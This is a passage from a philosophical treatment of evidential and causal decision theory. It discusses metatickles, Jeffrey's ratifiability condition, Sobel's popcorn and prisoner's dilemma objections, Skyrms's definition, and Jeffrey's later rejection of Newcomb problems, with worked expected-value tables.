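Huttegger does not claim that the agreement is universal. It depends on the agent's acting with what he calls integrity, which means that her choice rests purely on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she accepts as correct. If she thinks the predictor knows something about how she chooses that she can't discover by reflection, some of the correlation may survive and she may end up taking one box. The woman in the cinema seems to be in a similar position, since she thinks a signal she cannot see could overturn her decision. A defender of Huttegger could therefore set the signal version aside. The version with the manager is harder to exclude, because there her choice may depend only on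 her attitudes and her decision rule.

### The popcorn case in Huttegger's model

Huttegger worked out his model only for Newcomb's problem. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) applied it to a problem in which each act looks worse as soon as the agent leans towards it. Death has told Tereza that he is coming for her tomorrow, and he reliably predicts whether she will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Surviving is worth 10, dying is worth 0, and fleeing subtracts 1 from either. If s is the probability that Death goes to Aleppo given that she stays, and f is the probability that he goes there given that she flees, then V(stay) = 10s and V(flee) = 9 − 10f. These are equal when s + f = 0.9.

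Khan thinks s and f most plausibly meet at their average, because both reflect Death's reliability and neither deserves more weight. If they start at 0.01 and 0.99, they meet at 0.5 and Tereza stays. If their sum had started below 0.9, she would have fled. But a deliberating follower of CDT reaches neither decision, and her probability of fleeing settles a little below one half. Huttegger's evidential agent could match this only if her probabilities took some other route and arrived at exactly the right moment, which Khan considers forced.

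She draws from this the general test that the details of the model matter if and only if the acts can be tied when states are independent of acts. With two acts and two states, such a tie is possible at some probability strictly between 0 and 1 exactly when neither act is at least as good as the other in both states. Khan's test therefore picks out the cases that Sobel had said Eells neglected.

The popcorn case fails the test, because the acts are tied when the probability of popcorn is 5/11 whichever she does. The outcome depends on where 0.95 and 0.01 meet:

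| How the two probabilities meet | Common value | V(go) | V(stay) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lower rises to the higher | 0.95 | 9.0 | −1.9 | Go |
| They meet at their average | 0.48 | −0.4 | −0.96 | Go |
| The higher falls three times as fast as the lower rises | 0.245 | −5.1 | −0.49 | Stay |
| They meet at her initial probability of popcorn | 0.029 | −9.42 | −0.06 | Stay |

If the two probabilities move at constant rates, she stays as long as the higher one falls at least 12 per cent faster than the lower one rises. The idea of a metatickle does not determine the rates that precisely.

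Khan's reason for using the average is also weaker here. Tereza has no evidence about where Death will be apart from her own choice, whereas the woman in the cinema has grounds for thinking that the vendor has sold out. The plain average gives equal weight to what she would believe if she went and what she would believe if she stayed, although she initially gave going a probability of only 0.02. Weighting the two figures by her initial probabilities for the acts gives 0.029, and on EDT, as on CDT, she should then stay. This weighting is a sensible way to preserve her evidence about the vendor, but it adds an assumption to Huttegger's model, whose own assumptions are compatible with every row of the table.

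## Jeffrey's ratifiability condition and Sobel's case against it

Jeffrey's revision of EDT requires less self-knowledge than Eells's defence. The agent only has to suppose that she has decided on an act and ask whether she would still want to perform it. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey called an option ratifiable if, on the hypothesis that the agent will finally choose it, no other option has a higher desirability. Ratificationism is the doctrine that the acts worth choosing are the ratifiable ones. Jeffrey also put it as a maxim: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

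Sobel stated the condition more exactly. Let a* be the decision to do a. The desirability of an act b, given that decision, is

V(b | a*) = P(S₁ | b & a*) × D(b & S₁) + P(S₂ | b & a*) × D(b & S₂).

The act a is ratifiable if and only if V(a | a*) ≥ V(b | a*) for every alternative b.

These probabilities exist only if the agent thinks she might decide on a and nevertheless do b. Such a slip differs from a change of mind, because a decision she later reverses was not her final one. Jeffrey's examples were a stroke that prevents someone from confessing and a secret dose of sodium pentothal that makes him confess against his decision.

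Suppose that in Newcomb's problem a decision is as good a sign of the prediction as the act would be, and that slips in carrying out the decision are unrelated to the prediction. After deciding to take one box, the agent gives the million a probability of 0.9 whatever she then does, so V is 900,000 for taking one box and 901,000 for taking both. After deciding to take both, V is 100,000 for one box and 101,000 for both. Only taking both boxes is therefore ratifiable. For Jeffrey's smoker, V is higher for smoking than for quitting by 4.9 after a decision to quit and by 4.6 after a decision to smoke, so only smoking is ratifiable.

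The supposed decision plays the role that the metatickle played for Eells. Joyce's encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* points out that this assumes the agent's knowledge of what she will choose screens off her act from any state it does not influence. Whether it does depends on what she would learn about the state if she slipped and performed an act other than the one she chose.

### Two prisoners who think alike

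Jeffrey tested his rule on a prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners must each confess or stay silent, and neither can influence the other. Each figure is the first prisoner's prison sentence, written as a negative number.

| | Other confesses | Other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −4 | 0 |
| Stay silent | −10 | −1 |

Confessing is dominant. But the first prisoner believes that the two of them think alike, so she treats her own act as a strong clue to his. Sobel described the probability that they act alike only as nearly 1. If it is 0.95, then

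V(confess) = 0.95 × (−4) + 0.05 × 0 = −3.8

V(silent) = 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−10) = −1.45

EDT recommends silence, as it would whenever this probability exceeded 10/13, or about 77 per cent. Jeffrey thought this was bad advice.

To apply the new rule, Jeffrey also assumed that once a prisoner supposes she has made a particular decision, she no longer treats what she actually does as evidence of what the other prisoner will do. If she decides to confess, she is 95 per cent sure that he will confess, and she would be just as sure if some accident then kept her silent.

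| | V(confess) | V(silent) |
|---|---|---|
| After deciding to confess | −3.8 | −9.55 |
| After deciding to stay silent | −0.2 | −1.45 |

Confessing has the higher V in both rows, so it is ratifiable and silence is not.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision is likely to affect the other in the same way. A prisoner who has decided to confess is nearly certain that the other has decided to confess too. If she then found herself silent, she would infer that the same influence had silenced him. The probability that they act alike is therefore 0.95 even when she fails to carry out her decision. After either decision, V is −3.8 for confessing and −1.45 for silence. Silence is therefore the only ratifiable act, though Jeffrey still had no doubt that she should confess.

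This result requires a fairly strong connection between the slips. Let q be the probability that the other prisoner acts as she does when she slips. After a decision to confess, V is 9q − 10 for silence, which exceeds −3.8 only if q is above 0.69. After a decision to stay silent, V is −4q for confessing, so silence is ratifiable if q is at least 0.36. If q is between 0.36 and 0.69, both acts are ratifiable, and she needs a way to choose between them. In Jeffrey's procedure, as Joyce's entry describes it, the agent first discards the unratifiable acts and then maximises expected utility among the rest. If she uses V for the second stage, as a theory without causal notions requires, she will stay silent in this range too.

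Jeffrey found van Fraassen's variant more plausible than his own version, but Sobel doubted this. The prisoner is nearly certain to do what she decides, and changes of mind don't count as slips, so only events like strokes and secret drugs could interfere. She has no reason to think that these would happen to her if and only if they happened to the other prisoner. A better story might involve twins who both tend to freeze under questioning, although someone with that tendency should be less confident of carrying out her decisions. This doubt mattered little to Sobel's argument, because the variant is possible and he thought that was enough to refute the rule.

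### Are slips random?

The same case threatens the metatickle defence. Suppose R describes all the prisoner's beliefs and desires, she knows R, and R screens off her choice from what the other prisoner does. Armendt points out that her slips do not result from her beliefs, desires or deliberation, so knowing R does not remove a correlation between her slips and his. Her act may therefore still be evidence about what he does, even if her choice is not.

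Armendt worked out a condition that would close the gap, which he called symmetric fallibility. For each state S, slips in the two directions must be equally probable:

P(she confesses & chose silence | R & S) = P(she is silent & chose to confess | R & S).

The slips then cancel out, so her probability of confessing in each state equals her probability of choosing to confess in that state. Since R makes her choice independent of the state, her act is also independent of it. Van Fraassen's prisoner violates the condition because, if the other prisoner confesses, she is more likely to slip into confessing than into silence.

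Eells and Sober argued for a similar condition. In the passage that Armendt quotes, they hold that a rational agent should regard the direction of any slip as random with respect to the outcome that concerns her, and that decision theory would otherwise not suit her problem. This reply would protect Jeffrey's rule as well as Eells's defence, because the prisoner learns nothing about the other prisoner from a random slip.

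Armendt's objection that a bias can fall well short of making deliberation pointless applies to slips too. Suppose that each prisoner carries out a decision 99 times in 100, and that their slips nearly always coincide. A prisoner's deliberation still almost always determines what she does, but once she has chosen to confess, EDT ranks silence higher, because her silence would be a sign that the other prisoner is silent too. Armendt seems right, since whether two people's slips tend to coincide is a question of fact, and an agent might have good evidence that they do.

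### Popcorn after the decision

Sobel returns to the woman in the cinema and the hidden signal for his own objection, which does not need accidents that happen to two people at once.

Suppose she decides to go. According to Sobel, deciding this would make her nearly sure there is popcorn. If she then failed to go, the reason would be something like a stroke, which has nothing to do with popcorn. So her probability of popcorn is 0.95 whether she goes or stays.

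Now suppose she decides to stay. Going all the same would still point to the signal, so her probability of popcorn remains 0.95 if she goes and 0.01 if she stays. With the values used earlier, the results are:

| | V(go) | V(stay) |
|---|---|---|
| After deciding to go | 9 | −1.9 |
| After deciding to stay | 9 | −0.02 |

Only going is ratifiable. Sobel thought staying was plainly her only sensible choice, since she is nearly sure there is nothing to buy. He considered this objection more decisive than van Fraassen's because its assumptions are natural.

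A defender of Jeffrey could question what Sobel assumes about slips after a decision to stay, because in the original story the woman expects the signal to change her mind, and a change of mind is not a slip. Sobel answered that she might go intentionally, knowing what she was doing, without making a new decision. He thought that a decision precedes every deliberate act but not every intentional one. This is believable, since people often get up for a snack without deciding to, even after resolving not to. The signal also doesn't have to explain every such lapse. If q is now the probability of popcorn when she goes despite having decided to stay, V(go) is 20q − 10, which exceeds V(stay) once q reaches one half.

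Treating these slips as random, as Eells and Sober proposed, would not fix the rule. After a decision to stay, her probability of popcorn would be 0.01 even if she went, so going would have a V of −9.8, and staying would become ratifiable. But going would also be ratifiable, and its V before any decision is higher by about 9, so the two-stage procedure would still select going to the lobby.

Sobel's claim about the decision to go is easier to dispute, because a decision based on her own calculation is no better evidence of popcorn than her inclination was. On this view, her probability of popcorn after deciding to go would stay near 0.03, and V would be about −9.4 for going and −0.06 for staying, so going would not be ratifiable. If Sobel is right about the slips, staying is not ratifiable either, and the rule recommends neither option.

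### Skyrms's definition

Skyrms defined ratifiability without mentioning slips. His version supposes the act itself, where Jeffrey's supposes a decision, and it compares causal expected utilities:

U(b | a) = P(S₁ | a) × D(b & S₁) + P(S₂ | a) × D(b & S₂).

An act a is ratifiable if U(a | a) ≥ U(b | a) for every alternative b. Here U(b | a) is the utility of b, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have if she learned that she was doing a. U(a | a) equals V(a), but U(b | a) generally differs from V(b). Rabinowicz, in *Ratifiability and stability*, calls the same property stability. The economist Robert Aumann reached it independently while studying equilibrium in games, where no player who learns her own part has a reason to depart from it.

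With this definition van Fraassen's variant causes no trouble. The supposition that the prisoner confesses makes it 95 per cent probable that the other confesses, and she uses this figure to evaluate silence too. Only confessing is ratifiable, however their slips may be related. In the popcorn case the definition gives:

| | U(go) | U(stay) |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing that she goes | 9 | −1.9 |
| Supposing that she stays | −9.8 | −0.02 |

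Both acts are ratifiable, so the rule no longer excludes the act that Sobel considered rational, but it does not select that act either.

Skyrms proved that an agent who pursues an act that is ratifiable in this sense will not end up thinking another act better. Once she is certain that she will do a, supposing that she does a changes none of her probabilities, so if a is ratifiable it has the highest U. This holds even if the probabilities of the states given the acts change during deliberation, provided that they change continuously and a stays ratifiable throughout some final period. But the result concerns the opinions she finishes with, so it applies to the woman whether she ends up certain that she will go or certain that she will stay.

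She needs a further rule to decide between the two acts. If she chose the one with the higher V, she would go to the lobby. Maximising U on her initial opinions would keep her in her seat, but she would then be using CDT to choose. The definition also relies on the causal notions that Jeffrey had introduced ratifiability to avoid, because she must first separate her acts from the states that they cannot influence. Skyrms concluded that an agent who has drawn this distinction can identify the right act more simply by maximising U.

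Causal decision theorists had no such reason to avoid the idea. Schwarz recalls that in the early 1980s people often responded to supposed counterexamples to CDT by adding a ratifiability constraint. Harper and Armendt disagreed about this constraint in the three-act example, where B is the only ratifiable act. The constraint is harder to apply when no act satisfies it. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, discusses Andy Egan's case of a man who could improve his country by shooting its king. The man may have a brain lesion that gives people the nerve to shoot but makes their hands tremble. Shooting is worth 10 without the lesion and −10 with it, and refraining is worth 0. His probability of having the lesion is 0.75 if he shoots and 0.125 if he refrains. U for shooting is therefore −5 supposing he shoots and 7.5 supposing he refrains,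 so whichever act he settles on, the other looks better.

Joyce argues that the man should not act on his initial opinions, because they leave out the evidence that his own preference for shooting gives him about the lesion. He should deliberate until that evidence no longer changes his estimates. The probability of the lesion is then one half, shooting and refraining both have a U of 0, and Joyce concludes that the man may rationally do either.

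### Jeffrey's later views

Jeffrey did not hold ratificationism for long. In 1981 he thought that it solved Newcomb problems, but by the second edition of his book he admitted that it gave the right solutions in "many (alas! not all)" of the troublesome cases. Sobel suspected that Jeffrey had added the words in brackets at the last minute, after van Fraassen's variant had persuaded him that the rule failed.

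In a note to *Decision*, Jeffrey says he recast ratifiability in papers of 1988 and 1993, while still treating Newcomb problems as decisions. The main text includes a model of deliberation, for which he cites the 1988 paper. The agent's choice and the prediction are like separate draws from one urn, which contains tickets marked "1" and "2" in an unknown proportion. Her own draw is evidence about the proportion, and so about the prediction. At first she considers every proportion equally likely, but as she deliberates she becomes confident that nearly all the tickets are of one kind. The more confident she is, the less she would learn from a draw. At stage t, the probability of the million given one box exceeds its probability given both by 1/(t + 3). This difference starts at one third and falls below 0.001 once t passes 997, and from then on V favours taking both boxes. If each stage lasts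 a thousandth of a minute, she prefers both boxes after about a minute.

She reaches this preference whichever kind of ticket she comes to expect, because taking both boxes is dominant. In a problem without a dominant act, her preference could depend on which kind she had come to expect, and Sobel's objection to Eells would apply again.

Jeffrey finally decided that the problems themselves were at fault. In a genuine decision, he argued, the probabilities of the states given the acts stay constant while the agent's probabilities for her acts change. Newcomb problems, as he understood them, also fix the probabilities of the acts given the states, and this leaves nothing for her to decide. Let A be taking one box and M the presence of the million. By Bayes's theorem,

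P(A) / P(not A) = [P(A | M) / P(not A | M)] × [P(M | not A) / P(M | A)].

If P(M | A) and P(A | M) are both 0.9 and P(M | not A) is 0.1, the right-hand side is 9 × 1/9 = 1, so her probability of taking one box must be one half. She cannot become more confident of either choice without changing one of the other probabilities. Jeffrey compared Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's picture of a staircase on which people keep climbing and arrive where they started, where each step makes sense but the whole does not. In his last book, *Subjective Probability* (2004), he still denied that Newcomb problems were genuine decisions.

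This argument works only if all three figures stay fixed, but the version of Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right nine times in ten specifies only the probabilities of the million given each choice. P(A | M) can then change as the agent makes up her mind. Joyce replied in 2007 that a deliberating agent can in any case outweigh earlier correlations. He argued that her beliefs about the acts immediately open to her are so close to the causes of those acts that she creates new evidence about what she will do, and that she is free to believe she will take both boxes. He concluded that Newcomb problems are real decisions and real counterexamples to EDT.

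Joyce also thought that Jeffrey's worries about ratificationism were not compelling, but that valid ratificationist arguments tacitly presuppose CDT. Van Fraassen's prisoner example helps explain why. To show that confessing is ratifiable, one must compare it with staying silent after deciding to confess. If the prisoners' slips in carrying out their decisions tend to coincide, the first prisoner's silence would be good evidence that the other was silent too, and a purely evidential comparison favours silence. The comparison favours confessing only if she keeps his probability of confessing at 0.95 on the ground that her silence would not affect him, which is how CDT calculates U.
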